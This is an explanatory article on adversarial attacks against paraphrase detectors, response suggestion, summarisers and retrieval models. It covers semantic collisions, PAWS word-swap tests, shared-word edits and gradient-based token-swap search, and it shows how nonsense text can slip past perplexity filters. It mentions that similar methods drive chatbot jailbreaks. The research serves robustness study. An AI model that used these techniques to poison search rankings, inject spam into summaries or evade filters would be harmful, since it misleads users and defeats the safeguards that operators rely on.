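# Adversarial attacks on paraphrase identification, response suggestion and extractive summarisation

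## What do these models compute when they judge two texts similar?

In paraphrase identification, response suggestion and extractive summarisation, a model compares texts and gives each comparison a similarity score. It then accepts a text if the score is high enough, or ranks the highest-scoring text first. An adversarial attack is an input designed to make a model fail. These models are vulnerable to semantic collisions, which are texts that a model scores as similar or relevant to an input despite being unrelated to it in meaning. In *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020) built such texts against models for all three tasks and for document retrieval, the task search engines perform.

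### The tasks and their data

Paraphrase identification means deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing. Shi and Huang (2019), in *Robustness to Modification with Shared Words in Paraphrase Identification*, name plagiarism detection and duplicate question matching as uses. On the question-and-answer site Quora, each distinct question is meant to have a single page, so people who ask for the "most populous state in the USA" and people who ask which state has the most people should land on the same page.

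In response suggestion, a program picks a reply to a message from a pool of ready-made candidates. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) describes the version in Google's Inbox by Gmail, which at the time helped write 10% of all replies sent from phones. Extractive summarisation condenses a text, such as a news story, by copying out its most important sentences. The PreSumm system, from *Text Summarization with Pretrained Encoders* (Liu and Lapata, 2019), scores every sentence in an article and takes the top three, skipping any that repeats a three-word sequence from a sentence already chosen. Document retrieval ranks documents by their relevance to a query. In current practice, according to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), a fast model first fetches perhaps 50 documents, and a slower "reranker" then picks the best three or five.

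"Similar" is a loose word for what these programs measure. For example, "Yes, I did" is a good reply to "Did you print the document?", but the two don't mean the same thing. Each program is a neural network, and training adjusts its weights (internal numbers) until pairs that people have marked as matching score high and other pairs score low. What counts as similar therefore depends on the training data, and four datasets recur in this research.

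The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC) contains 5,801 pairs of sentences from online news, and human judges accepted 67% of the pairs as equivalent. Dolan and Brockett (2005), in *Automatically Constructing a Corpus of Sentential Paraphrases*, acknowledge that the standard for equivalence was loose. They also kept only pairs with at least three words in common, which excludes paraphrases in entirely different words. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) has over 400,000 pairs of real questions marked as duplicates or not. Quora's first sample contained too many duplicates, so the company added non-duplicates, some of them questions on related topics. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, adopted a version for their language-understanding benchmark in which 63% of pairs are non-duplicates.

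*Personalizing Dialogue Agents* (2018) introduced Persona-Chat, which contains 10,907 dialogues (162,064 utterances) between pairs of crowdworkers who each played an assigned character. In the usual test, a model has to pick the true next utterance from 20 candidates, of which the other 19 are chosen at random from elsewhere in the data. CNN/DailyMail consists of news articles with their publishers' bullet-point highlights. *Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend* (2015) used the articles for question answering, and summarisation researchers adopted them later. *SummaRuNNer* (2016) reports an average of about 28 sentences per article.

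### Three ways to score a pair

A network can't compare words directly, so it first turns text into numbers. An embedding is a list of numbers by which a model represents a text, and one can treat that list as an arrow in a space of many dimensions (768 in the models below). The standard comparison of two embeddings $u$ and $v$ is their cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

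The numerator is the dot product, found by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. The denominator divides out the lengths of the arrows. In two dimensions, $(3,4)$ and $(6,8)$ point the same way and have cosine 1, while $(3,4)$ and $(4,-3)$ are at right angles and have cosine 0. Many systems skip the division and use the dot product alone. Length then affects the score, so $(3,4)$ scores 25 with itself but 50 with $(6,8)$. Dot-product scores also have no fixed maximum, whereas a cosine never exceeds 1.

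A bi-encoder embeds each text separately and compares the two embeddings. Humeau, Shuster and colleagues (2019), in *Poly-encoders*, write the score of a candidate reply $b$ for a context $a$ as

$$S(a,b)=y_a\cdot y_b,\qquad y_a=\mathrm{red}(T_1(a)),\quad y_b=\mathrm{red}(T_2(b))$$

Here $T_1$ and $T_2$ are transformers, networks that output one vector per token (a word or piece of a word). The function "red" reduces those vectors to a single one, which in the experiments is the first. A candidate's embedding doesn't depend on the context, so a system can compute it once and reuse it for every later message.

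A cross-encoder takes both texts together, joined end to end (written $a\oplus b$), and outputs one score. For a yes-or-no task such as paraphrase identification, Song and colleagues use

$$S(a,b)=\sigma\big(f(a\oplus b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where $f$ is the raw output of the network and the sigmoid $\sigma$ squeezes it into the range from 0 to 1. A raw output of 0 becomes 0.5, and 3 becomes about 0.95. Inside the network, every token in one text can affect how the network represents every token in the other. This usually gives better accuracy, but the system can't store anything in advance, and the whole network has to run again for each pair. Humeau and colleagues timed the difference on a graphics processor. With 1,000 candidate replies the bi-encoder needed 19 milliseconds and the cross-encoder 2.6 seconds; with 100,000 it was 22 milliseconds against an estimated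 266 seconds.

They proposed the poly-encoder as a compromise. It keeps one stored vector $y_b$ per candidate but represents the context by $m$ vectors instead of one. Let $h_1,\dots,h_N$ be the token vectors of the context and $c_1,\dots,c_m$ be "codes" that the model learns in training. Each code produces its own weighted average of the tokens, and the candidate then decides how much each average counts:

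$$y_a^i=\sum_j w_j^i\,h_j,\quad w^i=\mathrm{softmax}(c_i\cdot h_1,\dots,c_i\cdot h_N)$$

$$y_a=\sum_i v_i\,y_a^i,\quad v=\mathrm{softmax}(y_b\cdot y_a^1,\dots,y_b\cdot y_a^m)$$

The softmax turns any list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, and the final score is again $y_a\cdot y_b$. Substituting one line into the other gives

$$S(a,b)=\sum_j \alpha_j\,(h_j\cdot y_b),\qquad \alpha_j=\sum_i v_i\,w_j^i$$

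which is the compact form that Song and colleagues use. The weights $\alpha_j$ depend on the candidate, so a candidate influences which parts of the conversation it gets compared with. It also means that a stored collection can't be searched by looking up the nearest vectors to one fixed point, and *Augmented SBERT* (2020) counts this against poly-encoders for large collections.

Starting from BERT (a pre-trained transformer from 2018), Humeau and colleagues got 81.7% accuracy on the 20-way Persona-Chat test with the bi-encoder, 83.7% with a 360-code poly-encoder and 84.8% with the cross-encoder. These gaps are small compared with the differences in speed, which helps explain why bi-encoders are still widely used. *Lychee-Reranker* (2026) reports that embedding models built on large language models, such as Qwen3-Embedding and NV-Embed, now dominate and typically keep the bi-encoder design.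 Cross-encoders do the reranking, and the formula *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) gives for them is essentially the one used in the BERT years. Late-interaction models keep a vector for each token and match texts token by token. In *UIBK-Embedding* (2026), Abdallah, Ali and Jatowt argue that a single vector captures the topic of a text while token matching finds exact names and phrases, and their model combines the two.

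### Accepting a pair and picking a winner

How a program uses the similarity score matters as much as how it computes it. A paraphrase detector classifies two sentences as paraphrases if $S>0.5$. The midpoint is a meaningful threshold because training labels each pair 1 or 0, and the decision on one pair doesn't depend on any other text. An attacker therefore has to move a single score across a fixed threshold. The defender could raise the threshold, but the detector would then reject some real paraphrases.

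Response suggestion has no such line. Henderson, Al-Rfou and colleagues (2017), in *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply*, trained a bi-encoder to make the true reply $y$ to a message $x$ probable relative to other replies:

$$P(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{S(x,y)}}{\sum_k e^{S(x,y_k)}}$$

Adding the same amount $f(x)$ to the score of every reply to a message multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by $e^{f(x)}$, which cancels, so training can't determine the absolute level of the scores. Replies to two different messages can both score 17 without fitting equally well, and no score indicates that every candidate is bad. If all 20 candidates are bad, one of them still ranks first. Smart Reply's threshold is in a separate "triggering" model, which doesn't check the reply but estimates from the incoming email whether the user is likely to type a short one.

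A term that depends only on the candidate reply does not cancel when candidates are compared. Henderson and colleagues deliberately add such a term, based on how common a reply is, so that "Yes, I did" can beat the more specific "It's printed". Some other property of a candidate could likewise raise its score for every message.

An attack can therefore fail against a score cut-off but succeed against a ranking. When Song and colleagues inserted fairly fluent collisions into CNN/DailyMail articles, the collisions scored 0.37 on average, against 0.51 for the real summary sentences. A cut-off of 0.5 would reject a sentence scoring 0.37. But the summariser only ranks sentences, and 77.7% of the collisions finished in its top three because most sentences in a news article also score low. Ranking can also protect a system, since a high-scoring collision still fails if the right answer scores higher.

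### Adversarial examples and collisions

Most research on attacks against language models concerns a different error. In an ordinary adversarial example, the attacker changes the input slightly without changing its meaning, but the model's output changes. Song and colleagues cite earlier work in which putting dots or spaces between the letters of a word made a classifier of toxic comments miss insults that a person could still read.

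A semantic collision is the "inverse" of an ordinary adversarial example. The attacker replaces a matching text with one that has a different meaning, and the model's output stays the same. In one example, the input asks whether cannabis oil cures cancer or the sellers are hoaxing. A paraphrase detector built on BERT or its close relative RoBERTa should accept only a rewording of that question, but the attacked detector was at least 99% confident that "Pay off your mortgage der Seller chem Wad marijuana scarcity prince" was a paraphrase. "Seller" and "marijuana" do echo the question, but no one would accept the string as a paraphrase of it.

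Adversarial examples succeed when a model reacts to unimportant differences between texts, while collisions succeed when it ignores important ones. Training a model to disregard small changes therefore won't obviously help against collisions and could plausibly make them easier. Some attacks fit neither description. Shi and Huang changed "purpose" and "life" to "measure" and "value" in both questions in a pair. Each question now meant something else, but the two were still paraphrases of each other. BERT's prediction changed from "paraphrase" with 99.4% confidence to "not paraphrase" with 85.2% confidence.

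### What the attacker controls

In every task the attacker supplies some of the text and leaves the rest unchanged. Against a duplicate detector, the attacker submits a spam question, hoping the site will merge it with someone else's popular question so that readers of that question see the spam. Against a search engine, the attacker inserts a sentence into an irrelevant document to raise its ranking for a chosen query. Against a summariser, the attacker inserts a sentence into an article, hoping it will appear as the summary.

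For response suggestion, the attacker needs to get his text, perhaps containing an advertisement, into the pool of candidates and wants it ranked first. This is the least realistic of the four, at least for a system like Smart Reply. Kannan and colleagues built its candidate pool from sentences that occurred frequently across many users' emails and excluded unsuitable ones, so an outsider couldn't simply add a line. A chatbot that draws replies from a pool open to public contributions would be more exposed.

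An attack also depends on what the attacker knows about the model. With white-box access, he knows the model's weights and can calculate how each change to his text would move the score. With black-box access, he sees only the model's behaviour, such as the scores or rankings it returns. Song and colleagues assume white-box access throughout and leave black-box attacks to future work. Their assumption is reasonable for the models they attacked for response suggestion, summarisation and retrieval, because anyone could download the weights, but it would not hold for a company's private model.

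Finally, the attacker may have to get past a filter. The collision about mortgages and marijuana is gibberish, and an obvious defence is to discard gibberish automatically. The usual measure for this is perplexity, which expresses how improbable a language model finds a text. For a text of $T$ words (strictly, tokens) $w_1,\dots,w_T$ it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})\Big)$$

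where $P$ is the probability that the language model gives to each word after the ones before it. If every word gets a probability of 1 in 50, the perplexity is 50. Ordinary prose scores low and random word strings score high, as a rule. But perplexity measures predictability and not sense: a long run of "of of of of" is easy to predict, so it gets a low perplexity, and Song and colleagues made use of exactly this to slip nonsense past the filter.

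## Do paraphrase detectors recognise meaning or shared words?

Song and colleagues' collisions are mostly gibberish or stilted prose, so they are a poor guide to how a detector handles ordinary sentences. Other researchers have tested detectors on readable pairs in which lexical overlap, the share of words two texts have in common, points to the wrong answer. A detector that recognised meaning would do about as well on these pairs as on any others, but the detectors of 2019 did far worse. Retraining and newer models have reduced this weakness but not eliminated it.

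### Same words, different meaning

"Flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York" contain the same words but mean different things. "Flights to Florida from NYC" means the same as the first phrase but shares fewer words with it than the second does. *PAWS* (Zhang, Baldridge and He, 2019) uses these phrases to introduce a dataset of the same name, short for Paraphrase Adversaries from Word Scrambling.

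The simplest way to embed a text is to count its words and ignore their order, which gives a "bag of words". With one entry each for *flights*, *from*, *New*, *York*, *to*, *Florida* and *NYC*, the first two phrases both become $(1,1,1,1,1,1,0)$, and the NYC version becomes $(1,1,0,0,1,1,1)$. The cosine similarities with the first phrase are then

$$\cos(\text{original},\text{reversed})=\frac{6}{\sqrt6\,\sqrt6}=1,\qquad \cos(\text{original},\text{NYC})=\frac{4}{\sqrt6\,\sqrt5}\approx0.73$$

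So a word count gives the reversed trip a perfect score and ranks it above the true paraphrase.

BERT receives the order of the words, so it needn't make this mistake. But little in its training data penalised it for ignoring order. Of the roughly 400,000 pairs in QQP, only about 1,000 have identical bags of words, and 80% of those are paraphrases. That leaves about 200 pairs from which a network could learn that reordering words can change the meaning. Word overlap also helps to predict the label across the whole dataset. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) measured overlap as the number of distinct words found in both questions divided by the number found in either. It averaged 0.51 for duplicates and 0.34 for other pairs. A model given only single words and two-word sequences reaches 83.2% accuracy on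 QQP, according to Zhang and colleagues.

Zhang and colleagues built harder pairs from real sentences in QQP and Wikipedia. A program labels each word with its part of speech, or as a person, place or organisation, and the sequence of labels becomes a template. The program refills the template from left to right with the sentence's own words, placing each word only where its label fits. "New York" and "Florida" are both places, so they can switch positions. Most refillings are nonsense, so a language model scores the partial sentences and the program keeps the 100 best at each step (beam search). It accepts the best new sentence only if its log-probability is at most 3.0 below the original's. Only about 3% of candidates remained after these steps. People then corrected or rejected the new sentences, five raters judged each pair, and the experiments used only pairs on which at least four raters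 agreed.

Swapping usually changes the meaning, so 67% of the swapped QQP pairs and 88% of the swapped Wikipedia pairs were not paraphrases. A detector trained on these pairs alone could learn the opposite shortcut, that sentences with identical words are not paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues therefore added back-translation, in which one program translates a sentence into German and another translates it back. This tends to reorder and reword a sentence without changing its meaning, and the raters judged 94.9% of the resulting pairs to be paraphrases. The translation programs handled Quora questions poorly, so only the Wikipedia portion of PAWS includes such pairs. Paraphrases make up 31.3% of the 12,665 pairs in the Quora portion, PAWS-QQP, and 44.2% of the pairs in the Wikipedia portion.

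After training on QQP, BERT classified 90.5% of ordinary QQP test pairs correctly but only 33.5% of the 677 PAWS-QQP test pairs. Five other models, some much simpler, scored between 29.0% and 38.9% on the PAWS-QQP pairs. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment and saw almost the same drop, from 90.9% to 34.5%.

A score of 33% is well below what coin-flipping would give and close to what a program would get by labelling every pair a paraphrase. That program would score 31.3% on PAWS-QQP as a whole. Zhang and colleagues don't give the share of paraphrases among the 677 test pairs, but it's probably a little lower, because their bag-of-words model, which should label nearly every such pair a paraphrase, scored 29.0%. Labelling every pair "not a paraphrase" would score around 70%. Zhang and colleagues also measured how well each model ranked paraphrases above other pairs, using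 the area under a precision-recall curve. A random ranking would score about the same as the share of paraphrases, roughly 30%, and BERT scored 35.1%. Its scores carried almost no information about which of these pairs were paraphrases, so a stricter threshold wouldn't have let it separate them well.

### What a detector learns from scrambled sentences

When Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on QQP plus the 11,988 PAWS-QQP training pairs, its accuracy rose to 85.0% on the PAWS-QQP test pairs and stayed at 90.5% on ordinary QQP pairs. The bag-of-words model gained only one point, because it discards word order. DIIN, a network with about 590,000 weights compared with BERT's more than 100 million, rose to 83.8%. So BERT's failure was largely due to its training data, not to a limit on what such a network can represent.

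The benefit of training on scrambled Quora questions carried over only partly to other text. On the ranking measure, DIIN scored 46.0% on the Wikipedia pairs after training on QQP alone, 70.5% when the scrambled Quora questions were added, and 92.9% when scrambled Wikipedia sentences were added instead.

Yu and Ettinger (2021), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Composition in Transformers*, doubt that the retrained networks understand word order. For 410 pairs of phrases with the same two words in reverse order, such as "law school" and "school law", they compared people's similarity ratings with the cosine similarity of the networks' embeddings. Training on PAWS-QQP did not generally improve the match, and for most of the five networks it slightly weakened the match in many layers.

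They suggest that the networks had found another shortcut. In PAWS-QQP, words tend to move only a short way in paraphrases and further in other pairs. Yu and Ettinger defined

$$\text{relative swapping distance}=\frac{\text{change in position of the first swapped word}}{\text{length of the longer sentence}}$$

and trained a simple classifier on this number alone. It got 71.3% of the test pairs right without seeing a single word. That sounds damning, but always answering "not a paraphrase" would do about as well. The retrained networks scored between 80.1% and 91.2%, so they must have used more than this distance. The phrase test is better evidence, although two words without a sentence around them are a long way from the question pairs that the networks trained on. The networks probably learned something real about swapped words, but it was narrower than a general grasp of how order affects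 meaning.

Some of the recovery is possible without training on PAWS pairs. To find QQP pairs that contradict the usual link between shared words and duplicates, Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues trained a bag-of-words model and collected the pairs that it never got right, or got right and later got wrong. Average word overlap in this collection was almost the same for duplicates (0.48) and other pairs (0.49), so it no longer distinguished them. A second round of training on these pairs alone raised BERT's accuracy on PAWS-QQP from 34.5% to 48.8%, which is still well below the score for answering "no" to every pair. Its QQP accuracy fell from 90.9% to 89.0%.

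### Changing the words that two sentences share

The two sentences in a PAWS pair share nearly all their words. Shi and Huang asked whether just a few shared words could mislead a detector when the sentences otherwise plainly differed. They also replaced shared words in true paraphrases, as in the "purpose of life" example.

To make a non-paraphrase, they combined the first sentence of one pair with the unrelated second sentence of another. One such pair was "How can I get my Gmail account back?" and "What is the best school management software?". Their program then replaced both "Gmail account" and "school management" with "credit score". The questions now had two words in common, but one still asked about recovering something and the other about software. BERT classified them as paraphrases. This attack resembles a semantic collision, but the program edits both sentences, whereas Song and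 colleagues' attacker leaves one unchanged.

The program looks for damaging edits in several steps. It considers only certain positions: for paraphrases, words that appear in both sentences; for non-paraphrases, a noun in each, a verb in each or an adjective in each. It never changes very common words such as "the". For a position $i$ in sentence $P$ and a position $j$ in sentence $Q$, a version of BERT trained to guess hidden words rates each possible replacement $w$ by

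$$\mathcal P(w)=\mathcal P(w\mid P\text{ without }p_i)\cdot\mathcal P(w\mid Q\text{ without }q_j)$$

Multiplying the two probabilities favours words that fit both sentences. The program first blanks out each pair of positions and keeps the few versions that most reduce the detector's score for the correct answer. It then tries the candidate words in those blanks and again keeps the versions that reduce the score most. This is another beam search, and it continues until the detector gives the wrong answer or the program reaches its step limit. The program uses only the detector's scores, so black-box access would be enough if the system reveals them.

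The table gives BERT's accuracy in per cent on 1,000 examples from each dataset, half of them paraphrases. The last column is for a BERT that Shi and Huang trained further on batches of original examples mixed with about 10% modified ones.

| Examples | Original | Modified | Modified, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| QQP, paraphrases | 89.0 | 33.4 | 53.0 |
| QQP, non-paraphrases | 99.6 | 14.8 | 79.0 |
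| QQP, all | 94.3 | 24.1 | 66.0 |
| MRPC, paraphrases | 94.0 | 45.6 | 81.0 |
| MRPC, non-paraphrases | 100.0 | 2.0 | 93.0 |
| MRPC, all | 97.0 | 23.8 | 87.0 |

On MRPC non-paraphrases, BERT correctly rejected all 500 pairs of unrelated sentences, but it rejected only 2% of them after the program inserted some shared words. These scores can't be compared directly with BERT's 33.5% on PAWS-QQP, because Zhang and colleagues chose their pairs without using BERT's predictions, while Shi and Huang's program tried many edits and needed only one to change BERT's answer.

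An edit can also change whether two sentences are paraphrases. Shi and Huang showed crowdworkers 100 modified examples from each dataset, all of which had fooled BERT. The majority vote of three workers matched the intended label for 79% of the QQP examples and 88% of the MRPC examples, compared with 92% and 95% for unmodified ones. Agreement was lowest, at 70%, for QQP pairs intended as paraphrases. The search stops when the detector's output differs from the label, so it will tend to select examples where the label is wrong and the detector is right. Discarding BERT's apparent errors at the rate at which workers rejected the labels lowers its reported error rates, but still leaves it wrong on about 61% of the modified QQP examples and 66% of the MRPC ones.

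Retraining helped BERT a lot, but on the full MRPC test set, where the non-paraphrases come from related news sentences, BERT's accuracy on non-paraphrases fell from 66.4% to 55.2%. Retraining helped other detectors less reliably. The accuracy of BiMPM, an older type of network, rose from 0.2% to just 0.6% on modified MRPC non-paraphrases.

### Same meaning, different words

If a detector relies on shared words, it should also miss paraphrases that have few of them. MRPC is a poor test of this, because all its pairs share some words. Nighojkar and Licato (2021), in *Improving Paraphrase Detection with the Adversarial Paraphrasing Task*, paid crowdworkers to write the missing kind of pair. Each worker saw a sentence and had to express the same meaning in as different a form as possible, for a reward in dollars of

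$$\text{reward}=\frac{m}{(1+e^{5b})^2}$$

Here $m$ is 1 if each sentence implies the other and 0 if not, and $b$ is the pair's score on BLEURT, an automatic measure of similarity that usually lies between −2.2 and 1.1. For a rewrite with the same meaning, workers earned 25 cents at $b=0$, nearly the full dollar at $b=-1$ and less than a cent at $b=0.5$. Of their 5,007 attempts, 53% kept the meaning and scored 0.5 or less on BLEURT.

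Nighojkar and Licato then tested a RoBERTa detector trained on paraphrases from Twitter. They used the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. The detector scored 0.222 on the workers' pairs and about 0.35 on MRPC. On a held-out quarter of the new pairs, training on the other three quarters raised its score from 0.218 to 0.440. Adding about 138,000 pairs from a text generator trained on the same reward raised it to 0.525.

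These figures need some caution because the pairs were labelled by a second, larger RoBERTa model, not by people. The model labelled a pair as paraphrases if it predicted that each sentence implied the other, and some of its labels are plainly wrong. It labelled "Break a leg!" and "Fracture a leg!" as equivalent, but not a pair whose only real difference was that one sentence placed Fort Lauderdale in Florida. BLEURT is also an imperfect stand-in for lexical overlap. It gave "Treatment successful." and "The treatment was succesful." (with the worker's typing error) a score of −0.871, which would suggest they had very little in common. The detector was clearly weak on the new pairs, but part of its low score reflects disagreement between the two models, and it is hard to tell how much of the rest comes from a lack of shared words.

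### Language models as judges

One can now ask a large language model whether two sentences are paraphrases instead of using a specialised detector. *PARAPHRASUS* (Michail, Clematide and Opitz, 2024) tested this with the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3, Meta's open model. On PAWS-X, which contains PAWS pairs in seven languages, Llama was wrong 44.7% of the time. Answering "no" to every pair would have been wrong 44% of the time. Asking whether the sentences were "semantically equivalent" or "expressing the same content" reduced the error somewhat, and adding four worked examples brought it down to 33.2% at best. The old bias towards acceptance remained. With the plain prompt, Llama accepted 79% of the English training pairs, of which 44% are paraphrases.

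A much smaller model, XLM-R, was wrong on only 15.2% of PAWS-X after training on English PAWS pairs. But across all ten datasets in the PARAPHRASUS benchmark, which includes PAWS-X, its error rate (averaged by type of task) was 27.5%, against 20.9% for Llama with the plain prompt. One of the other datasets contains only sentence pairs that people had rated between 0 and 3 out of 5 for similarity, so none are paraphrases. XLM-R classified 46.6% of them as paraphrases, and Llama 12.9%.

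XLM-R had thus learned to detect swapped words but missed much larger differences. This is probably because the two sentences in every non-paraphrase pair in its training data used nearly the same words, so the data contained no easy non-paraphrases. Zhang and colleagues had avoided this by mixing PAWS with QQP. Michail and colleagues tried replacing some of the hard non-paraphrases with random sentences. Replacing a quarter reduced the overall error to 26.3%, but replacing three quarters raised it to 36.8%, and they could not settle on an explanation.

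Llama also rejected true paraphrases. It classified "The girl was saddened by the disaster" and "The disaster saddened the girl" as non-paraphrases with all three wordings of the question. The two sentences share most of their words, so Llama can't be relying only on word overlap.

Some newer models are much better at scrambled sentences. Deng (2026), in *Computation Over Geometry*, sampled PAWS-X so that paraphrases and non-paraphrases had almost equal lexical overlap. Models were measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen non-paraphrase, so 0.5 is guessing. When asked for a yes-or-no answer, Qwen2.5 models scored from 0.92 with 3 billion weights to 0.99 with 32 billion, while Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B scored only about 0.61.

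Yet a model can evidently distinguish the pairs internally and still answer the question badly. Deng gave Llama 3 and Mistral both sentences of each pair in one input and trained a simple linear classifier (a "probe") on each model's internal state at the last token. The probe scored 0.90 on Llama 3 and 0.92 on Mistral, and it fell to chance when Deng replaced the second sentence with a random one. PAWS has been public since 2019, so some of these models may have seen it in training, but the probe kept its advantage over separate embeddings when Deng replaced the content words with made-up ones. These are all open models well behind the best commercial systems of late 2026, which would probably do even better on PAWS.

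Doing well on PAWS doesn't make a model a dependable judge of paraphrases in general. In *SPARTA*, Zinkovich, Antonov and colleagues (2025) needed a judge to check rewordings produced by automated attacks on image models. They labelled 310 rewordings themselves and compared the labels with verdicts from Qwen3-32B, a successor to Qwen2.5. With a simple prompt, Qwen3 accepted 96% of the valid paraphrases, but only 48% of the rewordings it accepted were valid. Detailed instructions, worked examples and two automatic filters raised the 48% to 67%, but the share of valid paraphrases missed rose from 4% to 15%. The standard was strict, since even a change in capitalisation or final punctuation made a rewording invalid, and a laxer one would have made Qwen3 look better. However, language models also accepted an attack that turned "the sauce" into a riddle about a component that is neither main ingredient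 nor garnish, even though there were hardly any shared words that could have misled them.

### Embeddings and word order

Many current systems rely on bi-encoders rather than prompting a language model, and these still largely have the weakness that PAWS exposed. In Deng's test, typical embedding models scored between 0.55 and 0.65, and the best of 19 reached 0.70. One of them, E5-Mistral-7B, scored only 0.61 despite its 7 billion weights. Matching the word overlap made the test harder than ordinary PAWS-X, where surface features still help a little. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.705 on the English PAWS-X pairs for BLEU, which only counts shared word sequences.

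Cross-encoders read the two sentences together, but this did not guarantee success. Among those released as rerankers, BGE-reranker-large scored 0.94 in Deng's test, but Jina's reranker scored 0.64 and two trained on Microsoft's MS MARCO search data scored about 0.55. Deng's explanation is that the weaker models score whether a passage is relevant to a query. The two flight phrases are about the same topic, so a relevance score is unlikely to distinguish them.

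After training on PAWS, the embedding model BGE-base passed the test with a score of 0.93, but its score on overlap-matched QQP pairs fell from 0.83 to 0.69, and its agreement with human similarity ratings dropped sharply. As with XLM-R, learning to handle scrambled sentences made the model worse at other comparisons.

Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, gave models a sentence, a paraphrase of it and a distractor that reused most of its words but had a different meaning. A model passed if the sentence and its paraphrase were closer to each other than either was to the distractor. Two recent embedding models, Qwen3-Embedding-8B and KaLM, were almost perfect when the distractor named a different person or thing. They did poorly when it changed only an attribute, such as a colour, or a relation, such as who did what to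 whom or the direction of a flight between New York and Florida.

How much this matters in practice depends on how often a collection contains near-identical texts with different meanings. Deng simulated a help page that finds the stored entry matching a user's query. With ordinary Quora questions, an embedding model's first choice was right 86% of the time, because shared words usually indicate that two people are asking the same thing. Deng then built a collection from PAWS sentences. When it contained both the correct entry and a word-swapped version of that entry, the first choice was right only 47% of the time. Another 300 queries had no correct entry, only a near-identical one with a different meaning, and the system answered 99% of them. Having Qwen2.5-7B check the embedding model's ten best candidates raised accuracy on the first group of PAWS queries from 47% to 90%, but the combined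 system still answered 55% of the queries that had no correct entry.

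## How is an unrelated text found that a model scores as similar?

An attacker who wants a collision for an input $x$ has to solve an optimisation problem, which Song and colleagues write as

$$\max_{c\in\mathcal X}\; S(x,c)\quad\text{such that } c \text{ and } x \text{ are semantically unrelated}$$

Here $\mathcal X$ is the set of possible texts and $S$ is the attacked model's similarity score. Trying every text is impossible, because BERT's vocabulary of about 30,000 tokens gives roughly $30{,}000^{20}\approx3.5\times10^{89}$ strings of 20 tokens. Even testing every single-token replacement in one such string would take about 600,000 runs of the model. White-box access lets the attacker identify promising tokens without running the model on each one.

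### Estimating the effect of a swap

The first layer of a network like BERT looks up an embedding, which is a list of numbers, for each token. The later layers compute the score from these numbers using smooth arithmetic, so someone who knows the weights can calculate the gradient, which is how fast the score would change as each number changes slightly. One run forwards through the network (a forward pass) produces the score, and one run backwards produces the gradient for every position in the text.

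*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) used gradients to find ordinary adversarial examples. Its main target was a news classifier that read text letter by letter. Changing "mood" to "mooP" in a story about a township's birthday changed the classifier's prediction from "World" with 57% confidence to "Sci/Tech" with 95%.

The same method works for whole words. Let $e_w$ be the embedding of the current word at position $t$ and $e_v$ the embedding of a possible replacement. If the score changed along a straight line between the two, the swap would change it by

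$$S_{\text{new}}-S_{\text{old}}\approx(e_v-e_w)\cdot\nabla_{e_t}S$$

where $\nabla_{e_t}S$ is the gradient at that position. This is called a first-order estimate. The part that involves $e_w$ is the same for every replacement, so, as *CamoDocs* (2026) points out, ranking the words for one position only requires the dot product $e_v\cdot\nabla_{e_t}S$. An attacker can calculate this for the whole vocabulary at once. According to *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (2019), doing so costs less than a single forward pass.

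A toy example shows how far off the estimate can be. Suppose a text is a single word with a two-number embedding, and its score is the cosine similarity between that embedding and the target direction $(1,1)$. The vocabulary is $a=(1,0)$, $b=(0,1)$ and $c=(0.6,0.2)$. The text is currently $a$, which scores 0.707, and the gradient there is $(0,\,0.707)$.

| Replacement for $a$ | Estimated score | True score |
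|---|---|---|
| $b$ | 1.414 | 0.707 |
| $c$ | 0.849 | 0.894 |

The estimate ranks $b$ first, with a cosine above 1, which is impossible. $b$ is actually no better than $a$, and $c$ is the best word available. The straight-line assumption works for small moves, such as from $a$ to $c$, but the move from $a$ to $b$ is a quarter turn, which is too large.

Attackers therefore use the estimate only to shortlist words, then run the model with each one and keep the word with the best true score. Song and colleagues' baseline does this, starting from a repeated word, such as "the the the", and repeatedly swapping in the word that improves the score most. According to *GASLITEing the Retrieval* (2024), later attacks on search systems build on the same method, as do several "jailbreaks", which get chatbots to ignore their safety training. The paper's own attack, GASLITE, makes the estimate more reliable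 by averaging gradients over 50 random variants of the text, each differing from the current version by one token. *SilentRetrieval* (2026) still uses first-order estimates and rescores candidates to make up for their errors.

Collisions are in one way easier to produce with word swaps than ordinary adversarial examples, because the attacker has no meaning to preserve and can use almost any word. When Ebrahimi and colleagues swapped words to fool a classifier of film reviews, they had to preserve the meaning, so they allowed only close synonyms with the same part of speech. They succeeded on just 2% of the reviews that the classifier had got right. Even for collisions, though, swapping one word at a time may miss two words that help only when they appear together, because neither swap looks worthwhile alone.

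### Blending words

Song and colleagues avoid this by adjusting every position at once, and they do it with blends of words instead of real ones. Each position $t$ gets a list $z_t$ with one number, called a logit, for every word in the vocabulary. A softmax turns the logits into weights:

$$\check c_t=\mathrm{softmax}(z_t/\tau)$$

The result $\check c_t$ is a "soft word". The network receives the weighted average of the word embeddings, $\bar e_t=\sum_v\check c_{t,v}\,e_v$, instead of a single word's embedding. The temperature $\tau$ controls how evenly the weight is spread. With three words and logits of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, while a temperature of 0.1 gives the first word more than 0.9999. As $\tau$ approaches zero, the soft word approaches a real one.

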